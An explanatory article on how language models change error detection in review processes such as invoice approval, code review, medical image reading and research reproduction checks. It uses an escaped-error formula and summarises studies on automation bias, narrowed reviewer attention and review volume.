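# How generative AI changes error detection in review and compliance processes

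## What a review control does and how its error detection is measured

A review control is a step in which someone or something checks work for errors before it takes effect. Accounts departments check invoices before paying them, programmers read one another's changes before adding them to a product, and doctors read over the letters that go out under their names. These steps have mostly relied on one person reading what another has made. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, now write, comment on and sort some of this work, and in some places approve it. Whether more or fewer errors get through depends on which errors enter the work and which ones the people checking it still find.

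For example, when a firm pays a supplier's invoice, a clerk enters the supplier's name, the bank account, the amount and the order number. A manager compares the entry with the purchase order and the delivery note, then releases the payment or sends the entry back. Suppose the clerk enters 1,000 invoices in a year, 100 of them contain an error, and the manager sends back 80 of those. Her *detection rate*, the share of existing errors that a check finds, is 80%. The other 20 are *escaped errors*, which pass every check and take effect, here as wrong payments. If she also sends back 45 correct entries, those are *false alarms*, items that a check wrongly marks as errors. They take up her time and the clerk's, and delay payments that the firm owes.

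None of these figures measures how serious the errors are, because a wrong cost code and a payment into a fraudster's account each count as one error. Measuring seriousness requires the *error profile*, the mix of errors in a process by type, severity and frequency. Some errors are *omissions*, in which something is missing rather than wrong on the page. For example, a clerk leaves out a discount that the supplier had agreed to. The entry looks regular, so the manager has to know what should be there to catch the error.

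The firm knows how many entries the manager sent back, but it learns of the errors she passed only if they come to light later, and a supplier who is paid too little will write in sooner than one who is paid double. Suppose the clerk made 100 errors last year and the manager sent back 80 of them, but this year she sent back only 40. The clerk may have become more careful and made 50 errors, of which the manager still caught 80% and missed 10. Or the clerk may have made 100 errors again, of which the manager caught only 40% and missed 60. The firm sees 40 reported errors in both cases. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on patent offices, courts and journals, expresses this in symbols. With V items, a probability p that an item contains an error and a probability d that review detects it, the institution observes Vpd errors and misses Vp(1 − d). A fall in d lowers the first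 number and raises the second.

To estimate the detection rate, the firm needs a source of truth other than the manager's own decisions. It can use *re-performance*, which means redoing the work from the source documents instead of reading the finished result, on a sample of the entries she approved. It can also place known errors, called *seeded errors*, in the material and measure how often she finds them. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a medical example in which Evans and colleagues seeded a clinical reading session with a mammogram known to show cancer. Trained readers missed the cancer 30% of the time. An ordinary clinical trial cannot measure this miss rate, because a radiologist does not know what she has overlooked unless the cancer turns up later.

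Seeding errors can also give a misleading detection rate, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. Kunar cites a laboratory search task in which participants missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. A test batch in which every third invoice is wrong will probably overstate the share of errors the manager catches in ordinary work.

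### Four positions for a language model

A language model can enter the invoice process at four points. It can do the clerk's job and draft the entry from the supplier's document. It can add notes for the manager, for example that an amount does not match the order, while she still opens every entry. It can select which entries she opens. Or it can replace her and release payments itself.

Real workplaces mix these. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company about reviewing pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. Of those who said how they used AI for review, 46% had it generate comments and chose which to post, 23% let it post unedited comments automatically, and 13% used it to decide which pull requests to review first.

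A tool's position in the review process affects how its test results should be interpreted. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* describes how software that looks for prostate cancer in biopsies could be used as a first screen, a second read, a way to sort a heavy workload, or a quality check. The test covered only the software working alone, and the paper acknowledges that this does not show how pathologists would accept, change or reject its output. A model's own detection rate contributes to the control's detection rate, but the two can differ considerably.

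### The escaped-error formula

When a model comments and a person still looks at everything, four numbers settle how many errors escape:

escaped errors = E × [a(1 − c) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

*E* is the number of errors entering the review, *a* the share of them that the model flags, *c* the share of flagged errors that the person corrects, and *h* the share of unflagged errors that the person still finds. The two products inside the brackets represent the two ways an error can get through review. In *a*(1 − *c*), the model flags an error, but the person dismisses the flag or corrects the error wrongly. In (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*), the model flags nothing in the item, which makes it an *unflagged case*, and the person also misses the error.

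Suppose E = 100 and the manager alone finds 80% of the errors, so 20 escape. If a model flags 70 of the 100 and she corrects all of those, then a = 0.7, c = 1 and 30 errors remain. If she reads the unflagged invoices as well as she did before, h is 0.8 and 6 errors escape. If h drops to 0.5, 15 escape. At h = 0.3, 21 escape, one more than when she worked alone, even though she corrected every error the model flagged. She breaks even when 30 × (1 − h) = 20, which gives h = 1/3.

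Her detection rate on unflagged invoices, h, can fall from 80% to 33% before the model does net harm, which is a fairly generous margin. But the margin depends on c, the share of flagged errors she corrects. If she corrects only 90% of them, 7 escape and h must stay above 57%. If she corrects 80%, h must stay at 80%, which leaves no margin. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on food-assistance payments, varies the same quantities separately. Failed corrections reduced the performance of its combined review more than missed flags did, because a flagged case there gets no further ordinary review.

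So far E has stayed fixed, which is reasonable while the clerk still writes the entries. A model that drafts them may make fewer errors than the clerk, which would make the later checks easier, or it may add some. Suppose E rises to 120. If the model flags the added errors at the same rate as the old ones, 36 go unflagged, and the manager must find 4/9 of them to keep the total missed at 20. It seems at least as natural to assume that a model that has invented an order number may fail to flag it when checking the entry. If the model flags none of its own 20 errors, 50 go unflagged and the break-even value of h rises to 0.6.

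| Share of unflagged errors the person finds (h) | E = 100 | E = 120, 70% flagged | E = 120, none of the 20 added errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.2 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 18 | 25 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 25.2 | 35 |
| Break-even h (20 escape) | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.60 |

The formula also covers a model that selects which invoices to review. Nobody opens the invoices it leaves out, so h is zero and, at a = 0.7, 30 of the original 100 errors escape. Selection beats the manager only when a × c exceeds her own 80%. A model that flags errors for a reviewer also beats her above that level, whatever the value of h, and this can happen in practice. *Improved Efficiency and Lesion Detection in Small Bowel Capsule Endoscopy* compares doctors reading video from a swallowed camera with and without software that draws boxes around suspicious spots. With the software, they recorded no lesion that it had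 not marked, but they missed only 18 of 1,550 lesions, against 211 without it, because it marked nearly all of them. A control can therefore be much better even when the reviewer has stopped finding anything independently, provided that the model is good enough on the material at hand.

The formula leaves out severity and false alarms. Six serious errors that escape review may cost more than twenty minor ones. And if the model wrongly flags a tenth of the 900 correct invoices, the manager has to check 90 false flags along with 70 true ones, so c is unlikely to stay at 1 for long.

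### Bainbridge and the task that automation leaves behind

The manager has the same documents and skill as before, so it may not be obvious why h should fall. The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a psychologist's short paper about process plants, with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge observed that designers see the human operator as unreliable and automate what they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, plus the job of watching the machine.

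She thought people were badly suited to that job. Experiments on vigilance had found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Plants tried to hold the operator's attention by making him keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Skill also fades without use, so an operator who must step in when something has gone wrong is out of practice just when the task is unusually hard. The deeper difficulty is that the firm installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, so when he is asked to judge whether it is deciding correctly, he can check only whether the result looks acceptable.

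Bainbridge's account of operators monitoring automated processes only partly applies to office review. An invoice doesn't change while a manager reads it, and she can compare it with a purchase order, whereas Bainbridge's operator often had no independent reference. Where such a document exists, checking can be easier than producing. The difficulty of staying attentive does seem to carry over to a long queue of entries that are nearly always right. Initialling each entry is similar to keeping the operator's log, because a person can do either without noticing what the entry says.

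Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) made the link to language models explicit in *Ironies of Generative AI*. They focus mainly on lost productivity, and most of their evidence comes from programmers using the coding assistants of that time. They argue that the central change is from producing work to evaluating it, which means people start with less understanding of how the work fits together. In the studies they review, programmers found errors harder to locate in code they had not written, and some skimmed the output for familiar keywords and structures instead of reading it through.

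### Five ways in which the terms move

**People attend to what the model flags.** In earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues, people without medical training learned to search mammograms with software that drew a box around suspected cancers. They found more cancers when the box was in the right place. When the software boxed the wrong area, or showed nothing when a cancer was present, they missed far more than people who had no software. In the formula, this is a low h alongside a useful *a*. In Kunar's 2022 experiments, people missed fewer cancers overall, without more false alarms, when the boxes appeared only after they had searched the image.

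**The person puts in less effort.** Knowing that a second check will follow can be enough to cause this. Kunar also reports an eye-movement study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which readers who expected the software to come afterwards looked at less of the image on their first pass than readers who had no software. This overlaps with *automation bias*, the habit of accepting a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) uses a distinction from human-factors research between errors of commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem that the aid did not flag. (An omission here is a lapse by the reviewer, whether or not anything is missing from the page.) The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes both in its account of automation bias and adds that the size and persistence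 of the effect seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

Errors of commission, in which a reviewer follows a wrong suggestion, can be very common. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions were staged and wrong unusually often, so the figures do not transfer to a clinic, let alone to an accounts department. The review calls it plausible that fluent text from generative models strengthens this bias, but found no study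 that tested this directly.

Reviewers often defer to machines, but not always, so h cannot be treated as a constant. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, software replaced the first of two readers. After adjustment for whether the first opinion was right, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the software than a wrong one from a colleague, and the odds of a correct final decision were roughly twice as high. Final accuracy was still lower with the software (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms.

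**The model and the person may miss the same errors.** A *shared blind spot* is an error that both the model and the human reviewer tend to miss, and it can lower h even if the reviewer is as careful as before. In the invoice example, the manager finds 80 of the 100 errors when she works alone. Suppose the model flags 70 errors, all among those 80. Of the 30 left, she would find 10 and miss 20, so h is 1/3. The same number of errors escape as when she worked alone, because the model found only errors she would have found anyway. If the model's 70 instead include all 20 that she usually misses, she finds the remaining 30, so h is 1 and no errors escape. Her h can therefore range from 1/3 to 1 without any change in how well she reviews, depending only on how much her misses overlap with the model's. Without further information, only an h below 1/3 shows that she is missing errors she used to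 catch.

Overlap is hard to observe. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* covers 3,902 emergency scans for bleeding in the skull. At least one algorithm caught eight bleeds that both radiologists had missed, a difference that helps detection. But both radiologists and all three algorithms called 3,517 scans negative, and only the remaining 385 went to expert adjudication, so a bleed that all five missed would not appear in the results. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes one form of this problem, in which a model given a narrow task omits an unexpected hazard it could otherwise have reported, and the person who trusts the model is then poorly placed to notice the hazard.

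**The errors change.** A manager who has worked with a clerk for years knows which mistakes he tends to make, such as swapping digits, and looks for them. A model makes different mistakes. Simkute and colleagues cite programmers' experience that coding assistants introduce subtle bugs that a human author would not write. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said that they now met subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said less often. One developer they interviewed described an AI-written fix that solved the reported fault but would have disrupted the way nearly everyone viewed their mail. The team noticed only after the change had gone in. Another developer used to read reliable colleagues' work less closely, but now felt that every change needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's. So a drafting model can both raise E and lower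 h, even if its average draft reads better than the clerk's.

**Volume outgrows the time available for review.** Naito proposes, as an uncalibrated hypothesis, that V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items, L is the reviewer time each needs at the required depth, and C is the reviewer time available. A manager who has ten hours a week and needs six minutes for each invoice can check 100 a week. If 200 arrive, she gives each three minutes or leaves half of them unread. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern at a software company whose developers took up AI coding tools. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled.

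The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that reversals miss many defects. Like reported errors, reversals depend on someone noticing the fault. More AI review does not necessarily relieve the pressure either. Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and less difficulty in keeping up. Developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty, perhaps because overloaded developers are the first to use it.

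### Telling errors apart, or only objecting more often

The manager's detection rate can rise because she has become better at telling faulty invoices from sound ones, or because she is sending more of everything back. If she returned all 1,000 entries, her detection rate would be 100%, but her review would be worthless. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of experimental psychology, separates these two explanations. *Sensitivity* measures how well a reviewer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The *criterion* is how much evidence of a fault she requires before she objects. Sensitivity is calculated as d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a distance on the normal curve.

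An older mammography study shows why both rates are needed. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists each read 120 cases, including 31 cancers that had gone unreported at an earlier screening. With computer marks on the images, they identified cancer in 42.1% of the cancer readings, up from 32.2%, but they also recalled 23.9% of the women without cancer, up from 16.9%. Putting the pooled rates into the formula gives a d′ of about 0.50 without the marks and 0.51 with them. The pooling makes this rough, but on these figures the radiologists had become more willing to recall women and hardly any better at telling which ones had cancer. That change may still be worthwhile where a missed cancer is much worse than a needless recall.

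AI recommendations can shift a reviewer's criterion without anyone noticing. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a given theme was present in a set of words. Those who received AI recommendations, which were right 70% of the time, needed less evidence to say yes than those who worked alone. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would have missed the shift.

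When language models act as reviewers, their false alarm rate can also change while their detection rate stays nearly the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews, with errors planted in half of them. They varied only how detailed the attached account of checking steps was and whether each review named the restaurant it described. The models caught nearly every planted error in all conditions, though they were always shown the evidence needed to do so. In the most affected model, false alarms rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew more detailed, while in two of the five models they barely changed. Naming the restaurant on each review greatly reduced this effect but did not remove it.

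A reviewer can also become more willing to approve entries, and some of that is reasonable when she works with a model. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) derives from the theory that the best policy is to use two criteria, objecting more readily when the system raises an alert and approving more readily when it doesn't. In the invoice example, errors make up 10% of all entries but only about 3% of the unflagged ones, if the model raises no false alarms. A manager who approves unflagged entries more readily is responding to a real difference, but h still falls. How much more readily she should approve them depends on the model's quality. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI and finds that a general tendency to accept it helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can hurt when it is less accurate. The manager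 would need to know whether the model is more accurate than she is on her own invoices, and she can't determine that from the errors she happens to catch.

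## Code review with AI-written comments

In code review, a programmer's colleague reads a proposed change, comments on particular lines, and then approves it or asks for revisions. In a classification by Mäntylä and Lassenius, 77% of the issues reviewers found concerned how easy the code would be to understand and change later, for example duplicated code or misleading documentation, while 23% concerned what the program does. Language models can write comments of both kinds within seconds, so a reviewer may now start from a list of suggested problems.

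Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran a controlled experiment on how such a list affects the review. They recruited 29 programmers with a median of ten years' experience. All were working professionals except one graduate student who had worked in industry. The researchers planted a total of 48 issues in Java and Python versions of six small programs, including a maze generator, a stopwatch and a to-do list. One issue slowed a program by assembling text inefficiently. Another made a number converter produce wrong output by using base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal. The researchers left out bugs that crash a program, since programmers would rarely submit code that crashes.

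Participants reviewed up to three programs, each under a different condition:

- With no AI review, they had only the code.
- With a GPT-4 review, they also received comments that ChatGPT Plus had written in answer to a one-sentence request, and they could keep, edit or delete them.
- With the complete list, they received comments covering every seeded issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote these themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase them, and told participants that they were AI-generated. This imitated a future tool that misses nothing.

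The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 for each condition, which the researchers selected so that all three conditions had the same mix of programs.

| | No AI review | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues supplied at the start (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4 |
| Supplied issues that reviewers kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Seeded issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
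| Distinct lines with a comment, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time in minutes (mean / median) | 42 / 37 | 56 / 42 | 57 / 50 |
| Confidence from 1 to 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Reviewers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. Dividing the mean counts (7.1 out of 8.8) gives 81%, so the 89% is probably an average of each review's own percentage. After adjustment for program, language and experience, final reviews that started from GPT-4's comments contained 4.3 more issues (standard error 1.3, p < 0.01) and about 12 more sentences (p < 0.001).

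Reviewers with GPT-4's comments did not find more of the seeded issues, however. The median was 50% both with and without the comments. Tufano and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each condition changes the odds that a reviewer finds a given seeded issue. The coefficient for the GPT-4 review was −0.004 (standard error 0.351), which is an odds ratio of almost exactly 1, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 2. If the detection rate starts at 50%, that interval covers anything from a fall to 33% to a rise to 66%. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that GPT-4's comments helped, but it can't exclude a fairly large benefit or harm. The coefficient for the complete list was 4.71 (standard error 0.79, p < 0.001), because reviewers nearly always kept the comments they were given.

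The additional issues were, on average, less severe than the seeded ones. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 (need not hold up approval) to 3 (a showstopper). The seeded issues averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found unaided 1.8, and GPT-4's other issues 1.6. The difference between the seeded issues and the rest was statistically significant, with a medium effect size. The two raters agreed only loosely (a weighted kappa of 0.315, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), although they gave opposite ratings to just 5% of the issues. Tufano and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's comments led reviewers to report more low-severity issues but no more high-severity ones. "High-severity" here refers to the seeded issues as a group, most of which concerned maintainability, so the result is not specifically about dangerous bugs.

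The comments saved no time either. Reviews took longer on average with AI comments than without, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings as measurement errors. These results are too weak to show that the comments slow people down. Even reviewers given a complete, correct list of the seeded issues did not finish sooner. Tufano and colleagues attribute this to the time reviewers spent reading each comment, understanding it and checking it against the code. A company that wants people to verify a model's comments should probably allow time for that work.

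### Attention to the flagged lines

GPT-4's comments already covered 42% of the seeded issues on average, and reviewers given those comments ended at a median of 50%, so they added very little. By the escaped-error formula, they found roughly 14% of the issues GPT-4 had missed, assuming they kept all its correct flags. Tufano and colleagues think reviewers added so little because the comments led them to concentrate on the lines GPT-4 had pointed to.

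The places where people commented support this explanation. Individual reviews covered about as many lines in each condition, but together the manual reviews covered 484 distinct lines and the reviews that started from GPT-4 covered 371. On the Java number converter, three people working without AI raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had mentioned, while three people who started from GPT-4's comments raised three. The reviews therefore narrowed mostly by becoming more alike, which is a loss for a team that assigns two reviewers in the hope that they will catch different things.

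However, reviewers may read many lines without commenting on them, so their comments don't show everything they read. The 14% could also arise without any change in attention. Suppose people working alone find 50 of 100 seeded issues, and GPT-4 flags 42 issues, all among those 50. People would then find 8 of the remaining 58, or 14%. Complete overlap seems unlikely, but partial overlap seems plausible, so narrowed attention probably explains only part of the shortfall.

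Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used eye tracking to study 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all of the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot came out, but some segments carried a label attributing them to a fictional AI tool. Participants looked at the same code for longer when it had the label. They spent about 5 seconds longer on a six-line segment that otherwise took 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a complex 25-line segment. The length of their eye movements between points, which the researchers use as a sign of how closely someone reads, did not change (estimated effect 0.01, 95% interval −0.07 to 0.10).

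The label identified who wrote the code, whereas GPT-4's comments pointed to suspected faults. It also came with coloured highlighting, which may have drawn some of the additional attention. Khojah and colleagues placed faults in the files but did not measure whether participants found them, so it is unknown whether participants caught any by looking longer. In interviews, 12 of the 32 said they looked for different things in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency and expected fewer logical errors, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A reviewer's beliefs about the errors a model makes can therefore affect which errors she has a chance of finding, whether or not those beliefs are right.

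### How far the experiment carries

Tufano and colleagues warn that 29 participants may be too few to detect real differences. The programs in their experiment ran from 75 to 528 lines and needed no specialist knowledge. Finding every issue was still hard, and reviewers did so in only 12 of the 48 reviews done without the complete list. But a participant could read the whole program in one sitting, whereas someone reviewing a change to a large product may need to know how distant parts of the system depend on it. The experiment provides little evidence about errors involving such dependencies. It also gave participants no time to learn when to trust GPT-4, as they might over months of use.

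GPT-4 dates from 2023, several generations of models have followed it, and the researchers used it with a single generic prompt, so its 42% is no guide to what a current tool would flag. The complete list may better approximate a strong model on small programs, and reviewers who were given it had a detection rate that matched the list's. The finding that AI comments don't help with important issues may well no longer hold, but reviewers could still tend to accept the list and add little to it. Because the complete list contained no wrong comments, it can't show how reviewers would treat a tool that is nearly always right but occasionally badly wrong.

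### Reviewing code from an agent

Increasingly, a model also writes the code under review. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 36 people overseeing a coding agent, a program that writes and edits code on its own. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which cites the study, people were confident while missing defects because they ran generic checks and did not look for evidence that would reveal a fault.

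Each participant had the agent write six small Python functions. Two were correct, two were wrong and failed the automatic checks, and two were wrong but passed. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks where faulty code had passed (39%). In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. As with an unflagged case, the absence of a warning seems to have reassured people, even though they had been told the checks were limited.

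Success ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, and from 17% among the six beginners to 57% among the seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues also report that some participants saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, which Wang and colleagues' short account leaves out. More checking would not have been enough for those participants.

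The success rate rose from 28% in the first round of three tasks to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first solutions did. Practice may explain part of the increase. A visible failure seemed to sharpen attention only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is tentative and needs further research. The study had no comparison group reviewing human-written code, and participants needed only basic Python. The 39% success rate therefore describes how these participants did with this agent, and can't show whether using AI made them miss more defects.

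### Review volume and flat error figures

Reviewers in all these experiments had time to read the code, but those at the company that He and colleagues followed often did not. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026, when the company set out to double the number of merged changes per engineer. As each reviewer's load grew, the share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

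Reviewers do not seem to have reviewed AI-written changes less closely than others. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Changes with the company's AI label were about as likely to receive a human review as the others, drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merge. This suggests that review became thinner more because there was more to review than because people approved AI code with little scrutiny.

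Meanwhile, the usual quality figures barely moved. The share of pull requests that merged fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that reversed an earlier change declined slightly. Neither figure counts missed defects, so they do not show that the lost review had been catching little. A change merges when the reviewer sees nothing wrong and approves it, so a missed defect helps keep the merge rate up. A defect noticed later leads to a reversal only if the team traces it to that change and undoes the change instead of patching it.

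Suppose 1,000 changes merge in a year, 50 of them contain a defect, and the team notices and reverses 10. The reversal rate is 1%. The next year, 3,000 changes merge and 300 contain a defect, but the team has less time to look and reverses only 30. The reversal rate is still 1%, although the share of defective changes has doubled and the number of defects left in the product has risen from 40 to 270. He and colleagues add that the AI label may go to safer changes, and that these short-term measures miss outages and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. To measure the missed defects, a team would have to seed errors or re-perform reviews.

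Counts from other projects disagree about how often AI-written code goes unreviewed:

- *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that 79% of merged open-source changes by people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else.
- In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the median project merged almost nothing without review, whether a person or an agent had written it.
- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of changes without traceable AI use had a formal human review, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower.
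- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) finds that changes from four of five agents drew more comments on average than human ones, yet merged faster.

Part of the disagreement may come from different counting methods. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* calculates a rate for each project before combining the rates, so a few huge projects don't dominate the result. The decline in comments may also extend beyond AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for other changes.

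### Reading the code before the comments

Tufano and colleagues recommend that a reviewer read the code and submit her own comments before seeing the model's. They did not test this, and none of the code review studies described here compares how many defects reviewers find when they comment before seeing the model's comments and when they comment after.

*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues, 2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Ten participants each reviewed two real pull requests. For one, an assistant built on OpenAI's o4-mini model gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began. For the other, the assistant answered only when asked. The researchers chose this second approach partly because of Tufano and colleagues' finding about flagged lines. Participants generally preferred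 getting the review upfront, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but some preferred to ask when they knew the code or wanted more control.

These are preferences, and reviewers may well prefer the order in which they miss more problems. One engineer who liked the upfront review for large changes also feared that concentrating on its suggestions would lead to missing other problems. The engineer proposed that the assistant first summarise the change, and that the reviewer then look for issues before asking the assistant for any others. A colleague expected reviewers who normally skim a change and approve it to benefit most. For them, an upfront list could be an improvement even if it narrows their attention.

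Two older experiments that Tufano and colleagues summarise also bear on whether reviewers should read the code before the comments. Fregnan and colleagues found that reviewers were more likely to spot a bug in a file they inspected early than in one they inspected late, so order can matter. Spadini and colleagues had 85 people review code, some with existing review comments visible. The comments helped people find particular types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked, and holding comments back might lose that benefit. Kunar's mammogram experiments support reading first more directly, because showing the software's boxes after the search reduced misses.

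Tufano and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how much reviewers could gain by reading the code before they see the model's comments. If a person finds 50% of the issues alone, the model flags 42%, and their misses are independent, together they find 71%. The total could range from 50%, if the model flags only issues the person also finds, to 92%, if they find none of the same issues. These estimates assume that the reviewer accepts every correct comment and reads as carefully as she would without a second check to follow. One reason to doubt the second assumption is that the mammogram readers looked at less of the image when they expected software afterwards.

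Reading the code before the model's comments would take at least as long as a manual review, a median of 37 minutes in the experiment, plus the time to go through the comments. The company in He and colleagues' study would struggle to do that for every change, but it could do so for changes where a missed defect would cause serious harm. For the others, it could give the model's comments to the code's author before the review begins, as one WirelessCar participant suggested. The author could then fix some errors before the reviewer sees the code, and the reviewer would read it without the comments steering her attention. Tufano and colleagues mention this use as a subject for future research.

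## Checking published research with and without ChatGPT

Social scientists who publish a statistical study often release the data and code behind it. Another researcher can then run the code and compare its output with the numbers in the article, a check called *computational reproduction*. She can also read the code for mistakes, such as a step that merges two datasets wrongly and loses some of the people surveyed. A study can pass the first check and fail the second, because faulty code gives the same wrong number every time it runs.

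Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial of how ChatGPT affects both checks, reported in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*. They held seven one-day events between February and November 2024 for 288 researchers, from master's students to professors. They randomly formed 103 teams, usually of three people, and randomly assigned 33 to be human-only, 35 to be AI-assisted and 35 to be AI-led.

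Each team received a study from a leading journal in economics, political science or psychology, along with its data and code. Teams had seven hours to reproduce a few results the organisers had chosen, find coding errors, and propose and run two *robustness checks*, which are additional analyses that test how far a finding can be trusted. A check counted as good only if it was clear, feasible, new and relevant to the study's method.

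Every event used two studies containing errors that the organisers had found but not made public. These errors served the same purpose as seeded errors, with the advantage of being real mistakes in studies published by a journal. Some arose in preparing the data, such as a wrongly defined variable. Others were mismatches between the code and the article, such as an analysis that did not adjust for the factors the article listed.

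An error counted as *major* if it could in theory affect the claims under test, for example by altering the outcome that a study tries to explain. An error counted as *minor* if the team could easily fix it and it left the claims intact, such as a missing software package. Correcting a major error would therefore not necessarily have overturned the study's conclusion.

Human-only teams could not use any AI tool, while AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as much as they liked. AI-led teams could not read the article or look at the data or code, but they could ask ChatGPT for a summary. They uploaded the files and asked ChatGPT to do the analysis in its own Python environment. If that failed, they could run code on their own computers, but it had to be ChatGPT's code, and they could change only file paths and software settings. The organisers relied on the teams to follow these rules.

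### Similar reproduction rates, fewer major errors found

The p-values below compare the plain averages, and a value under 0.05 is the usual threshold for statistical significance.

| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led | p, human-only and AI-assisted | p, human-only and AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% | 0.697 | < 0.001 |
| Minutes to reproduction (mean) | 82 | 93 | 180 | 0.505 | < 0.001 |
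| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 | 0.049 | 0.002 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 | 0.441 | 0.430 |
| Teams that proposed two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% | 0.796 | 0.017 |
| Teams that reported running two good checks | 79% | 80% | 46% | 0.903 | 0.005 |

AI-assisted teams found 56% fewer major errors than human-only teams but did about as well on everything else. The unadjusted difference in major errors is only just statistically significant. After adjustment for team size, skill, whether teams attended in person or online, and the event and software, AI-assisted teams found 1.02 fewer major errors per team (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74, p = 0.006).

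The main analysis covers seven outcomes, so one of them might differ by chance. A strict correction multiplies each p-value by seven, which gives about 0.04 for the adjusted comparison and 0.34 for the unadjusted one. The evidence for a loss is therefore fairly good, but it depends on the adjustment. Much of the gap may also come from the human-only teams working in Stata, a statistics program, because they found significantly more major errors than all other groups.

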